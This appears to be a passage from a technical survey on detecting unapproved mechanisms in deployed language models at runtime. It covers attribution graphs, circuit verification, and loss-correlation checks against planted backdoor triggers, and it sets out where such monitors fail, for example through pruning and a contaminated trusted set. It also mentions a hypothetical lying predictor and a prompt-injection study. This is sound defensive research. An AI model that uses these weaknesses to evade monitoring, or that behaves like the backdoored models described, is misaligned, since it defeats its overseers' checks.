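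Nanda notes that the approximation is decent for small activations, such as the output of one head, and poor for large ones, such as the whole residual stream. Several refinements reduce the error. Relevance patching uses the same formula but changes the rules of the backward pass. *RelP* (2025) reports that it matches exact patching more closely in GPT-2 Small, especially in the residual stream and the feed-forward layers. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over several points between the live input and the reference. For component c, averaging the gradients at 6, 2.5 and −1 gives 0.36 and an estimated effect of −2.5, which is much closer to the actual −2.9. Each additional point requires another forward and backward pass.

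Nanda presents attribution patching as a way to generate hypotheses that more rigorous methods should then test. A runtime check could likewise use attribution to select a few components and exact patching to confirm their effects.

### Attribution graphs

A list of influential heads and layers doesn't show what each one contributed. This is a particular problem for feed-forward (MLP) layers, because a single layer takes part in many unrelated computations. Researchers therefore use a transcoder, a wider network trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from the same input, with only a few features active at a time. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs the activations at one point, a transcoder approximates the layer's computation, so it can replace the layer.

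In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) trained a transcoder for each MLP layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 10 billion tokens of text and 32 high-end GPUs. Each transcoder has 131,072 features, at most 128 of which are active at a time.

With transcoders, the operator can draw an attribution graph for one output. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the most likely output tokens. The weight of each edge estimates how much the first node contributed to the second. The algorithm starts from the output and works back along the strongest contributions. The full graph can have thousands of nodes, so researchers prune it. Zhao and colleagues keep the nodes and edges that account for a set share of the total influence on the output, for example 80 percent.

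Pruning can remove the evidence that a runtime check needs. Suppose that, under Bob's name, a feature for the real sum has 45 percent of the influence, a feature for the stated result has 25 percent, and the name has 8 percent. Another 12 percent comes from computation that no feature represents, and 10 percent is spread over many small features. The two largest features and the unexplained part add up to 82 percent, so an 80 percent cutoff removes the name, and the pruned graph could then look like correct addition.

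The unexplained part exists because transcoders don't reproduce the MLP layers exactly. Graphs represent the difference with "error" nodes, which can strongly influence the output but have no concept attached. If Bob's rule depends on something that no transcoder feature captures, most of the difference between the two rules could end up in the error nodes. A sensible check would use the trusted set to record their normal share of the influence and treat an unusually high share as a reason for an alarm.

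Zhao and colleagues also run the model with transcoders in place of its MLP layers while they build the graph, so the graph describes this substitute model. To use the graph as evidence about the deployed model, an operator would have to show that the two models give the same answers and reach them in the same way.

### Comparing a new graph with the audited one

A runtime check would use the same procedure to build graphs for the trusted inputs and for each new input, then measure how much the graphs overlap. A common measure, the Jaccard index, divides the number of edges two graphs share by the number that appear in either. Two graphs with 150 edges each, 100 of them shared, have an index of 100/200, or 0.5. The operator would raise an alarm if the new graph overlapped with the trusted graphs much less than they overlap with one another.

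Low overlap doesn't prove that the mechanism changed, because different circuits can carry out the same computation. Makou and colleagues suggest that when several routes carry the same information, a method that prunes edges has to keep some and drop others, and a small difference in the input can change which ones it keeps. They found the same pattern in a second task, subject-verb agreement. The circuits for common and rare words differed in all five models, but edges that appeared only for words of one frequency also worked for the others.

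Rephrasing a prompt may change the circuit more than swapping its words does. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 verb-agreement prompts in GPT-2 Small. The circuits fell into two groups by sentence template, and circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. They conclude that the model uses different circuits for different templates. Since a task can be phrased in countless ways, they doubt that anyone can find one circuit that covers it. Training models with mostly zero weights did not clearly solve the problem.

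If Wu and colleagues are right, an alarm on a new template may be warranted, because the model may have run a circuit that the audit didn't cover. Makou and colleagues recommend testing whether circuits from different phrasings work on one another's prompts. Auditors could do this before deployment and keep a separate reference graph for each group of prompts that has its own circuit.

### Circuit-based Reasoning Verification

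Zhao and colleagues, most of them at Meta, used attribution graphs to detect mistakes in a model's written reasoning. Their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), builds a graph at the last token of each reasoning step and reduces it to a fixed list of numbers of three kinds:

- overall figures, such as the number of active features and the model's uncertainty about the next token;
- statistics on how active and how influential the features are, and in which layers they occur;
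- measures of the graph's shape, such as how densely its nodes connect and how short the paths from input to output are.

A classifier made of many small decision trees then learns to separate correct steps from incorrect ones.

The researchers tested CRV on solutions Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote for three kinds of problem: true-or-false logic expressions, arithmetic expressions with single-digit numbers, and grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset. For logic and arithmetic, they kept a step only if a larger language model and a program agreed on whether it was correct. For GSM8K, they relied on the larger model. They discarded everything after the first mistake in a solution, because it is unclear whether a valid calculation from a wrong number counts as correct.

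The baselines included scores based on the model's output probabilities, measures of how activations change from layer to layer, and simple probes. The table gives the best baseline for each metric. The last two columns give the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95 percent of incorrect steps.

| Task | Incorrect steps | AUROC, CRV | AUROC, best baseline | False positives, CRV | False positives, best baseline |
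|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.2% | 0.759 | 0.588 | 79% | 88% |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 0.925 | 0.765 | 37% | 63% |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 0.702 | 0.626 | 80% | 86% |

CRV beat every baseline on all three tasks. On arithmetic, probes on the model's average activations scored only about 0.54, so the graphs contain information that those probes did not detect. CRV's advantage on arithmetic held as expressions grew from five operators to ten.

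These results are far from what a deployed monitor would need. In 10,000 arithmetic steps, about 120 would be incorrect. At the 95 percent threshold, CRV would catch 114 of them but also flag about 3,660 correct steps, so only 3 percent of the steps it flagged would be incorrect. On GSM8K, it would flag four out of every five correct steps.

The shape of the graph mattered less than the activity and influence of its features. Removing the shape measures raised the false positive rate on arithmetic only from 37 to 39 percent, while removing the statistics on feature activity and influence raised it to 49 percent. This is only one task, but it suggests that a runtime check should compare how strongly features act as well as which edges are present.

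When Zhao and colleagues built the graph at the end of the previous step, rather than after the step being checked, the AUROC fell from 0.925 to 0.860 on arithmetic and barely changed on GSM8K. An operator could therefore get a somewhat less reliable warning before the model writes the step.

### Transfer between tasks and two interventions

A classifier that had learned general signs of faulty computation should work on tasks it had never seen. CRV mostly did not.

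| Training data | AUROC on logic | AUROC on arithmetic | AUROC on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.759 | 0.696 | 0.444 |
| Arithmetic | 0.616 | 0.925 | 0.570 |
| GSM8K | 0.458 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
| All three | 0.652 | 0.905 | 0.706 |

The classifier trained on arithmetic scored 0.570 on GSM8K, below the best baseline, even though both tasks involve calculation. Training on all three tasks restored most of the performance on arithmetic and all of it on GSM8K, though not on logic. The signs of error therefore seem specific to each task, and the classifier needs examples of each kind, which an operator looking for an unknown mechanism does not have.

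Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the features CRV relied on helped cause the mistakes. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly computed 5 + 9 = 14 but then multiplied 7 by 14 instead of first adding 7. CRV flagged this step, and the researchers traced the flag to one very active feature in the last layer that they associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero and let the model continue from the same point, the model added 14 and 7 and reached the correct answer, 147.

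In the second case, the model had to evaluate −(5 + (4 × 9)). It correctly computed the parentheses as 41, but then subtracted 41 from −1 and got −42. After the researchers strengthened a multiplication feature, the model multiplied −1 by 41 and answered −41.

These interventions show that the features affect what the model does next. They are weaker evidence that CRV found the cause of the errors, because suppressing a multiplication feature would probably discourage multiplication even where it was correct. Zhao and colleagues present the first case as a proof of concept, not a general method of repair.

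CRV also looks for errors, whereas a runtime check has to detect departures from an audited mechanism. A classifier trained to find errors would learn to pass Bob's rule whenever its answer is correct, and to flag a slip in ordinary addition. An operator could instead fit an anomaly detector to the same graph statistics, using only trusted cases. That would suit a runtime check, but CRV's results don't show how well it would work.

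Another obstacle is computation. Zhao and colleagues write that CRV is too computationally intensive to be a practical verifier, because it needs a full set of transcoders, plus a detailed graph for every reasoning step. They intend it as a scientific instrument.

### Tracing each prompt in one forward pass

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) introduces ACC++, a method that explains why each attention head attended to the tokens it did. ACC++ uses only the model's weights and the activations from an ordinary run, so it doesn't need transcoders, patching or a reference prompt.

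A head computes a score for each pair of tokens:

score = x_dᵀ Ω x_s

Here x_d is the list of activations at the token that receives information, x_s is the list at the token that supplies it, and Ω is a matrix of the head's fixed weights. The head then converts the scores into attention weights. Singular value decomposition, a standard operation, splits Ω into separate channels. The activations are a sum of what earlier components wrote, so the score splits exactly into one term for each combination of component and channel. Franco and colleagues call these terms signals.

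ACC++ starts from the components that directly affect the output score. For each attention head among them, it ranks the signals by their estimated effect on the attention weight and removes them one at a time until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges in the circuit, and ACC++ repeats the process for the heads that wrote them. In the main experiments, the threshold was 2.5 divided by the number of tokens the head could draw on. With 20 tokens, the threshold is 0.125, so if a head places a weight of 0.80 on a name, and removing two signals lowers it first to 0.40 and then to 0.10, those two signals become edges.

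Franco and colleagues traced the circuits for 3,000 prompts in the Mary-and-John task, varying the order of the two names and using 15 wordings. They then grouped the circuits by how many signals they shared. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits formed two clear families based on name order. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller families based on wording. In Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models, neither name order nor wording separated the circuits cleanly.

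The two families in GPT-2 share an important attention head that copies the correct name to the output, but the head receives different signals in each. When the correct name comes second, the main signal marks it as the second item in a pair. When it comes first, the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. A check that only listed active heads would miss this difference, and it could miss the difference between Alice's rule and Bob's for the same reason.

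When circuits fall into families, an operator could compare a new circuit with the nearest trusted family instead of with one average circuit. The result for Gemma-2 2B is discouraging, because a model without clear families offers no obvious set of references, and deployed models are much larger.

The evidence that these circuits are accurate is encouraging but limited. They overlapped with reference circuits about as much as circuits from an earlier version of the method did, although they are much smaller, averaging 215 edges on Gemma instead of 7,086. Removing the traced signals also affected the model's performance more than removing random ones. But selecting signals because they account for a head's attention does not test whether the whole circuit can reproduce the answer. An automated procedure found a short description that fit significantly better than chance for 63 percent of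 signals in GPT-2 Small, but only 31 percent in Gemma.

The method is slow even though it needs only one forward pass, because most of the computation comes afterwards. Tracing took 5 to 10 seconds per prompt for the smaller models on a 28-core machine, and about a minute for Gemma-2 2B on an A100, a data-center GPU. At a minute per prompt, tracing a million prompts a day would occupy about 700 A100s, and Gemma-2 2B has only two billion parameters. An operator could more realistically trace only the outputs that a faster check had already flagged.

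ACC++ also doesn't trace what caused a feed-forward layer to write a signal. If such a layer adds the extra one to the first digit under Bob's rule, the circuit could include the layer's output but not the inputs that produced it.

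## Comparing an output with trusted examples by perturbing the weights

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, presented by Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes a check that slightly changes the model's weights many times and measures how its confidence in its answer responds. Screening and tracing instead examine activations from the run that produced the output. If correct addition produced both a new answer and the trusted answers, a change that disrupts addition should lower the model's confidence in all of them. If Bob's rule produced the new answer, the model's confidence in that answer should also respond to changes in weights that don't matter for Alice's sums.

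### From influence functions to a runtime check

The check measures confidence by the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to an answer. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and 0.5 gives about 0.69.

It adapts influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s to estimate how a fitted model would change if one example counted for more or less in the data. The classical formula for the effect of a training example z on the loss for another input x is:

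influence(z, x) = −∇ℓ(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Here ∇ℓ(x) lists how fast the loss on x changes with each weight. H, the Hessian, describes how the total training loss curves around the trained weights. For a model with two billion weights, H has four billion billion entries. It also usually has no inverse, because many combinations of weight changes leave the training loss the same.

In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) avoid the Hessian by sampling many sets of weights close to the trained ones and recording the loss on both examples for each set. Apart from the sign, their influence measure is the covariance of the two losses, or how much they rise and fall together across the samples. When they retrained image classifiers on different subsets of the data, this measure predicted the results about as well as the best Hessian-based approximation.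 It did worse on a small language model, which they attribute to the difficulty of sampling good sets of weights.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues made two changes so that the method would work on a deployed model. They compare the new input with a set of trusted examples instead of the training data, which an operator may not have. They also compute the loss on the model's own answer, because nobody has a correct answer for a live input.

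### The sampling procedure and the score

The operator divides the trusted examples into a sampling set, which guides the weight changes, and a comparison set. The language-model tests used 4,096 examples for sampling and 313 for comparison. The rest of the procedure runs on a copy of the model:

1. Record the model's answer to every comparison example and every new input.
2. Change the weights by combining a small step that lowers the loss on a few sampling examples, a pull back toward the trained weights, and a little random noise.
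3. Compute the loss on each recorded answer with the changed weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, starting each time from the latest weights, about 1,000 times.

Each changed set of weights is called a draw. The noise makes the draws differ, while the other two parts keep them close to the deployed model and reasonably good at its normal work. The score for a new input x is then:

score(x) = average, over comparison examples z, of the correlation between the losses on z and the losses on x

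This score is a correlation, so it lies between −1 and 1. A low score suggests a different mechanism, whereas in earlier sections a high anomaly score did. The example below uses made-up losses for two trusted sums and five draws.

| Answer | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Draw 5 | Correlation with sum 1 | Correlation with sum 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted sum 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 | | | |
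| Trusted sum 2 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | | | |
| New, Alice's rule | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| New, Bob's rule | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.17 | −0.26 | −0.04 |

The first correlation uses the difference between each loss and its series' average. Multiplying the two series' differences draw by draw and adding the products gives 0.095. The squared differences add up to 0.095 for the new answer and 0.10 for the trusted sum, so the correlation is 0.095/√(0.095 × 0.10), or 0.97.

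Covariance would be less reliable than correlation here, because losses on anomalous outputs tend to vary more. If each fluctuation in the loss on Bob's answer were four times as large, the covariance with sum 1 would be higher than for Alice's answer, but the correlation would still be 0.17.

Five draws are far too few in practice. The correlation between two unrelated series of five independent draws is typically about 0.5 away from zero, compared with about 0.06 for 250 draws. In an image test, Lyons Keenan and colleagues found that detection was unstable below 100 draws and fairly steady from about 250.

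### Why a hidden mechanism should respond differently

Changing a model's weights along "sharp" directions strongly affects its loss on trusted examples, while changing them along "flat" directions barely affects it. If someone planted a hidden mechanism by changing weights along sharp directions, the model's normal answers would change too, and ordinary testing would probably reveal it. A mechanism that leaves normal behavior intact should therefore lie mostly along flat directions.

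Under simplifying assumptions, the covariance between the losses on a trusted example z and a new input x is approximately:

Cov ≈ ∇ℓ(z)ᵀ Σ ∇ℓ(x), where Σ = (βH + γI)⁻¹

H is now the Hessian of the loss on trusted examples, I is the identity matrix, β sets how strongly the sampling penalizes higher loss, and γ sets how strongly it pulls the draws toward the trained weights. Σ describes how far the draws spread in each direction. They spread farther along flat directions than sharp ones. If the trusted loss depends only on sharp directions and the new loss only on flat ones, the covariance is zero.

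Detection can also work when two mechanisms share weights. Suppose the draws have a variance of 1 along one sharp direction and 4 along one flat direction. The loss on Alice's sums depends only on the sharp direction. Bob's rule reuses correct addition, so the loss on Bob's answer depends equally on both directions. The variance of that loss is 1 + 4 = 5, of which 1 comes from the direction it shares with Alice's sums. The correlation between the loss on Bob's answer and the loss on one of Alice's sums is therefore 1/√(1 × 5), or about 0.45, compared with 1 between the losses on two of Alice's sums.

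Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested these assumptions on an image classifier with about 12,500 weights, small enough that they could compute the whole Hessian. They trained it on 14-by-14-pixel handwritten digits and planted a trigger, a faint noise pattern that makes the network answer "0". The 208 sharpest directions contained 90 percent of the squared gradient for normal images, but it took 1,605 directions to reach the same share for images with the trigger. The weight changes that had planted the trigger also lay mostly along flat directions.

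The theory predicts successful detection when the square of the ratio between the predicted correlations for normal and triggered images exceeds 1. In this network it was 1.15, so the predicted correlation for normal images was only about 7 percent higher. The calculation assumes that every pair of gradients agrees in sign, which is the best case for the hidden mechanism. In the experiment, the gradients for triggered images agreed with the trusted ones less often than those for normal images did, so the real gap was probably wider.

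The derivation also requires the Hessian to be invertible, which it isn't in real networks, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues describe the result as geometric intuition. The smallest language model they tested is about 160,000 times as large as this classifier. The argument applies less well when a model uses the same parts for harmful and harmless choices. Christiano's imagined video predictor plans on every input and lies only when lying is useful, so it would depend on many of the same weights whether it lied or not.

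### Whether correlated losses show a shared mechanism

In an earlier experiment, *The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) applied the same kind of sampling to a small transformer that had learned addition and division modulo 97. Losses on two problems of the same kind often moved together, while the losses on an addition and a division had a covariance close to zero. Divisions with zero as the numerator, where the answer is always zero, formed a separate small group, perhaps because the model could answer them without dividing.

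This fits the theory, which predicts zero covariance between tasks that use entirely separate weights. But the two tasks also used separate sets of input symbols, which could also have separated the losses. Adam and colleagues did not know whether the model's two computations were separate, and they warn that the method reveals "functional correlation, not causation".

A shared word can also make one example influential for another. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested three older approximations to influence functions on small language models. They trained models with and without the sentences that contained a given grammatical pattern or fact, which let them identify cases the model had learned from those sentences. They then checked whether the sentences ranked most influential contained the pattern or fact.

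For phrases such as "there are few cars", up to 86 percent of the top ten sentences contained the pattern. The figure was at most 30 percent for words such as "himself" and at most 35 percent for facts. In the Wikipedia model, about two thirds of the top sentences for a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" mentioned only one of the two places. Sindlinger and colleagues studied training sentences and did not use the sampling method, but their results suggest that an answer from Bob's rule could correlate with trusted sums partly because it shares digits with them.

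### Results on planted triggers

In the language-model tests, a trigger in the prompt made the model reply with a fixed hostile phrase. The simple trigger was a tag, and the complex one was a short biography showing that the user was a software engineer. The table compares the average-correlation score with the best of four activation-based detectors, two of which use the Mahalanobis distance.

| Model and trigger | Training examples | AUROC, best activation detector | AUROC, loss correlation |
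|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, simple | 1,024 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2 2B, simple | 4,096 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, simple | 1,024 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, simple | 4,096 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 2B, complex | 16,384 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

People can also train a model so that activation-based detectors miss an anomaly. This method still detected the anomaly in the only such model tested, with an AUROC of 1.000.

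These scores are excellent, but the tests were easier than the problem a runtime check must solve. Every anomalous output was the same phrase, while the normal outputs were ordinary replies, so a simple text search would have caught them all. The losses may also have behaved differently because the outputs differed, regardless of the mechanism that produced them. The score also averages the loss over all the tokens in a reply. If an unapproved mechanism determined only 10 tokens in a reply of 500, they would be 2 percent of the tokens averaged. The sampling method would allow an operator to compare losses token by token instead.

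The image tests are harder in one respect, because a triggered image gets an ordinary label such as "airplane". They cover 25 combinations of seven attacks and four datasets from BackdoorBench, a public benchmark. The benchmark's defense effectiveness rating combines the fall in the attack's success rate with any loss of accuracy on normal images:

rating = (fall in attack success − fall in normal accuracy + 1) / 2

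A defense that does nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts the attack's success rate from 98 to 8 percent and lowers accuracy by 5 percentage points scores (0.90 − 0.05 + 1)/2, or about 0.93.

The best version of the method that judges images one at a time had the same average, compared with 0.83 for the next best defense. This version compares the new image with each class of trusted images separately and keeps the highest result. It also uses a variant of correlation that falls when two series differ in level or spread. Plain average correlation scored 0.89.

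These ratings are optimistic for an operator, because Lyons Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest rating in each test, which requires knowing which images contain the trigger. They did the same for the competing detectors, so the comparison is fair. The attackers had also put the trigger in 5 percent of the training images. With only 0.1 percent, the method averaged 0.63 and the strongest competitor 0.59, neither much better than doing nothing.

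The method responds to both planted triggers and unfamiliar inputs, which could cause more false alarms in a runtime check. In a test on a classifier of everyday objects, a version that compares all of the model's output probabilities separated familiar images from very different ones with an AUROC of 0.90.

### Perfect separation of Alice and Bob

The Alice and Bob model answers only "True" or "False" under either name, which avoids the problem of mismatched outputs. Using a trusted set of only Alice's cases, Lyons Keenan and colleagues separated Bob's cases from Alice's with an AUROC of 1.0.

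They did this offline, with all the test cases available at once. They computed the correlation between every pair of cases, turned each correlation into a distance, and drew a map that places similar cases close together. Each case's score was its average distance to the ten nearest trusted cases. Bob's cases are easier to distinguish when they are mapped together, because their losses move together. An operator judging the first Bob output has no other Bob cases to map it with.

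Unlike the tests by Johnston and colleagues, this one did not move from easy questions to hard ones or vary the names. The names themselves could therefore have caused the difference in losses.

On the map, the cases grouped first by answer and then by name. Two "True" answers can move together just because a weight change made the model more likely to output "True". A careful operator would therefore compare a new "True" only with trusted "True" answers.

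### Cost when outputs arrive one at a time

Lyons Keenan and colleagues ran the check on one H100, a data-center GPU, in batches of 939 samples with 1,000 draws. It took about 12 seconds per sample on Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B, while activation detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. The batch size matches their 313 trusted examples plus 626 test prompts. Dividing the total time by the test prompts alone gives about 18 seconds per prompt on Gemma and 39 on Llama.

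Inputs that arrive one at a time can't share the work this way. If the operator repeated the whole procedure for one new output, the model would still have to process all 313 trusted examples at every draw. Based on the batch times, that would take about an hour on Gemma and more than two hours on Llama.

The weight changes don't depend on the new input, so the operator could make them once and save them with the trusted losses. Each new output would then need 1,000 forward passes and no gradients. But each pass needs different weights, and 1,000 copies of Llama 3.1 8B take up about 16 terabytes at two bytes per weight. Loading them could easily take longer than the forward passes. The operator can instead collect outputs into batches, and either delay the answers or check them after users have seen them.

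Using 250 draws would cut the batch time on Llama to about 6.5 seconds per sample. The evidence that 250 are enough comes from a single image classifier, so an operator would have to repeat that test on the deployed language model. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest first running an activation monitor that needs little compute, then using their check only on what it flags. That saves most of the computation, but any anomaly the monitor misses goes unchecked.

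A related method needs much less computation per input. Quinzan, Munir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions*, approximate the Hessian once in advance. For each new prompt, they generate some code and estimate how far the weights would have to move to fit it. They flag a batch if the average shift is significantly larger than for known harmless prompts. They tested the method on three models with three to seven billion parameters. For prompts about login and access security, AUROC came close to 1.0 once about half the batch asked for insecure code. For a more varied set about cloud infrastructure and network protocols, it peaked between 0.88 and 0.98, depending on the model.

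This method judges only whole batches, and Quinzan and colleagues leave finding the individual bad prompts to future work. It also measures only the size of the shift, so it doesn't show whether the new output and the trusted ones depend on the same weights. A harmless but unusual request could require a large shift too.

### Stray cases in the trusted set

If some of Bob's sums get into the trusted set, the losses on a new Bob output will correlate with theirs, and the new output's score will rise. Lyons Keenan and colleagues measured this effect on an image classifier with one planted trigger. They replaced part of the comparison set with triggered images and recorded the AUROC for two ways of combining the correlations.

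| Stray images in the comparison set | Average over all images | Highest class average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| 1%, same trigger | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| 2%, same trigger | 0.971 | 0.968 |
| 5%, same trigger | 0.931 | 0.878 |
| 5%, different trigger | 0.983 | 0.997 |

The score that keeps only the highest class average starts out better but degrades more with contamination. The attack gives every triggered image the same label, so the stray images probably collect in one class and raise its average. A different trigger did almost no harm, presumably because it set off a different mechanism.

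The plain average is more robust because each stray case has little effect on it. Suppose the losses on a new Bob output have a correlation of 0.1 with Alice's cases and 0.9 with other Bob cases. If 5 percent of the comparison set comes from Bob, the score rises only from 0.10 to 0.14. The offline method that separated Alice and Bob perfectly could be much more fragile because it uses only the ten nearest trusted cases. Ten stray Bob cases might be enough to make every later Bob output look normal. The contamination tests did not include this method.

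The tests also used a clean sampling set. This set determines which weight changes count as preserving normal behavior, so if it contains Bob's sums, the sampling will favor weights that preserve Bob's rule too. In the language-model tests, the sampling set was 13 times as large as the comparison set. The classifier needed only 50 comparison images to reach an AUROC of 0.988, but the operator would still have to confirm which mechanism produced thousands of sampling examples.

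## Altering activations during inference to test the mechanism

An operator can repeat the auditors' interventions on a single live input, after the model has answered but before anyone sees the answer. This is more direct evidence than a distance or an attribution score, because the operator observes what the answer depends on. There are three tests:

1. Sufficiency: let only the audited circuit respond to the live input, hold everything else at values from a reference run, and see whether the answer survives.
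2. Necessity: disable the circuit, leave the rest of the model alone, and see whether the answer changes.
3. Interchange: replace one intermediate value in the circuit with its value from another input, and see whether the answer moves as the audited description predicts.

### The three tests on one sum

Suppose a user submits 12 + 14 = 50 under a name the operator has never seen, and the model answers "False". Both Alice's rule and Bob's give that answer. The reference run is 12 + 14 = 26 under Alice's name, for which the model answers "True". The table gives invented results for each rule the model might have used. Each number is the score for "False" minus the score for "True".

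| Run | If the model used Alice's rule | If the model used Bob's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, live input | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Full model, reference input | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Only the circuit responds to the live input | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Circuit disabled | 0.3 | 3.5 |
| Stated result inside the circuit changed to 26 | −2.6 | 3.1 |

In the sufficiency test, recovery is (3.4 + 2.0)/(4.0 + 2.0), or 0.9, under either rule. The circuit can produce this answer, but the agreement could be a coincidence.

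The operator disables the circuit by replacing its activations with their averages over the trusted set, which carry no information about this sum. The preference for "False" then almost disappears under Alice's rule but stays at 3.5 under Bob's, so the answer under Bob's rule doesn't depend on the circuit. If Bob's rule instead reuses the circuit's addition, disabling the circuit would change the answer under either rule, and only the interchange test would distinguish them.

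For that test, the operator changes the stated result from 50 to 26. Correct addition now gives "True", while Bob's rule compares 26 with 36 and still gives "False". Changing the result to 71 would not distinguish the two rules, because both would again give "False". The operator can choose 26 without knowing that Bob's rule exists, because 26 is the value that should change the answer according to the audited description.

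| Answer survives on the circuit alone | Answer changes when the circuit is disabled | Answer moves as predicted | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The audited mechanism produced the answer |
| Yes | Yes | No | The circuit took part, but in a different computation from the one described |
| Yes | No | Yes | The circuit was at work, and a backup can replace it |
| Yes | No | No | Another mechanism produced the answer or outweighed the circuit |
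| No | Yes | Yes | The circuit did part of the work, and the description omits the rest |
| No | Yes | No | The model used some of the circuit's components for something else |
| No | No | Yes | The circuit had some influence, but other components mattered more |
| No | No | No | The circuit played no detectable part |

Only three positive results support the safety argument without further investigation, and even those come from one input, where a recovery score can be misleading. Wu and colleagues found that extremely poor scores on individual prompts often come from how the score is defined, not from a defect in the circuit. For example, if the clean difference is 0.3, the corrupted one 0.1 and the patched one 0.5, recovery is 2.0, although the patched run is only 0.2 away from the clean one. When the clean and corrupted differences are this close, the operator should compare the raw differences.

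### Zeros, averages or another run

The operator has to choose values to replace the original activations. Setting them to zero is simple but arbitrary, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measure how strong each kind of replacement is. They asked four language models whether statements were true, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted. For a neuron with activation a on the live statement and a′ on its partner, a replacement value v has the dose:

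dose = 2(m − v)/(a′ − a), where m = (a + a′)/2

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the information that separates true from false, and −1 gives the neuron its value on the paired statement. Suppose the activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Replacing the 3 with 2, the midpoint, gives a dose of 0, but replacing it with zero gives −2, well past the value for the false statement. If the two activations are 3.0 and 2.6, zero gives a dose of −14. An operator who set this neuron to zero to remove its contribution would instead push the model hard toward the opposite answer.

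Replacing activations with averages gives a dose close to 0 over many pairs, but the dose can be far from 0 for any one pair. If the replacements come from another run, the dose depends on which run the operator picked. Without a matched partner for the live input, the operator can't tell how strong the intervention was.

The choice of replacement activations can determine whether a circuit is judged faithful. When Makou and colleagues replaced everything outside their circuits with averages, the circuits had an accuracy of 14 to 68 percent on the kind of token they came from. With zeros, accuracy in the three largest models was at most 0.5 percent. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* reports lower faithfulness with activations from other runs than with averages. One plausible reason is that an average still contains whatever the prompts have in common, so the circuit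 doesn't have to supply it. An operator should therefore use the same kind of replacement as the auditors so that the live score can be compared with theirs.

### Reference inputs and controls

Ahmad and colleagues could build matched pairs because their statements followed fixed templates. They made each false statement by substituting another answer of the same type, such as a different city. Users, however, send arbitrary text, so an operator could have another model make a small edit that ought to reverse the answer. Someone would have to verify the edit, and it should keep the same number of tokens so that positions line up. Averages over trusted runs avoid both problems but work poorly when inputs vary a lot.

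Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) encountered this limit in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, a study of prompt injection, in which text in the input is meant to make a model abandon its assigned instructions. When a model complied with an injection, they replaced its activations at one layer with the average from runs in which it had resisted. For injections hidden in retrieved documents on 300 topics, this made the model resist in up to 43.3 percent of cases, but a random vector of the same length did equally well. Wen and colleagues think the variety of topics diluted the average, leaving little information about compliance.

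Without the random vector as a control, 43.3 percent would have looked like a moderate success. In their main setting, Wen and colleagues used several such controls on prompts that the model sometimes obeyed and sometimes resisted.

| Replacement activations | Probability of resisting |
|---|---|
| None | 0.57 |
| Average of runs that resisted | 0.93 |
| A run that resisted, matched in content | 0.87 |
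| Average of runs that complied | 0.54 |
| Random vector of the same length | 0.15 |

The effect here is specific, since disrupting the model made it resist less and using activations from compliant runs changed almost nothing. The matched run worked nearly as well as the average, which suggests that an operator can get references for live inputs by sampling the same prompt until the model gives the other answer. This won't work for prompts the model always answers the same way.

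The addition model needs two controls. First, the operator swaps in the stated result from another sum that also ends in 50, which should change nothing. Second, the operator adds a random vector as large as the change from 50 to 26. If the random vector also turns "False" into "True", the swap from 50 to 26 may have worked only by disrupting the model.

### Passes and long answers

With one reference and one swap, the tests take five forward passes beyond the one that produced the answer: the reference run, the sufficiency test, the necessity test, a run to obtain the new value, and the swap. One reference is rarely enough. *The Hydra Effect* used activations from 15 other prompts for each ablation because the results varied substantially between prompts. An operator with 15 references, three swaps and a random control for each swap needs 40 passes, or 22 if the reference and source runs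 come from saved trusted cases. Gradient estimates of patching could help choose which tests to run.

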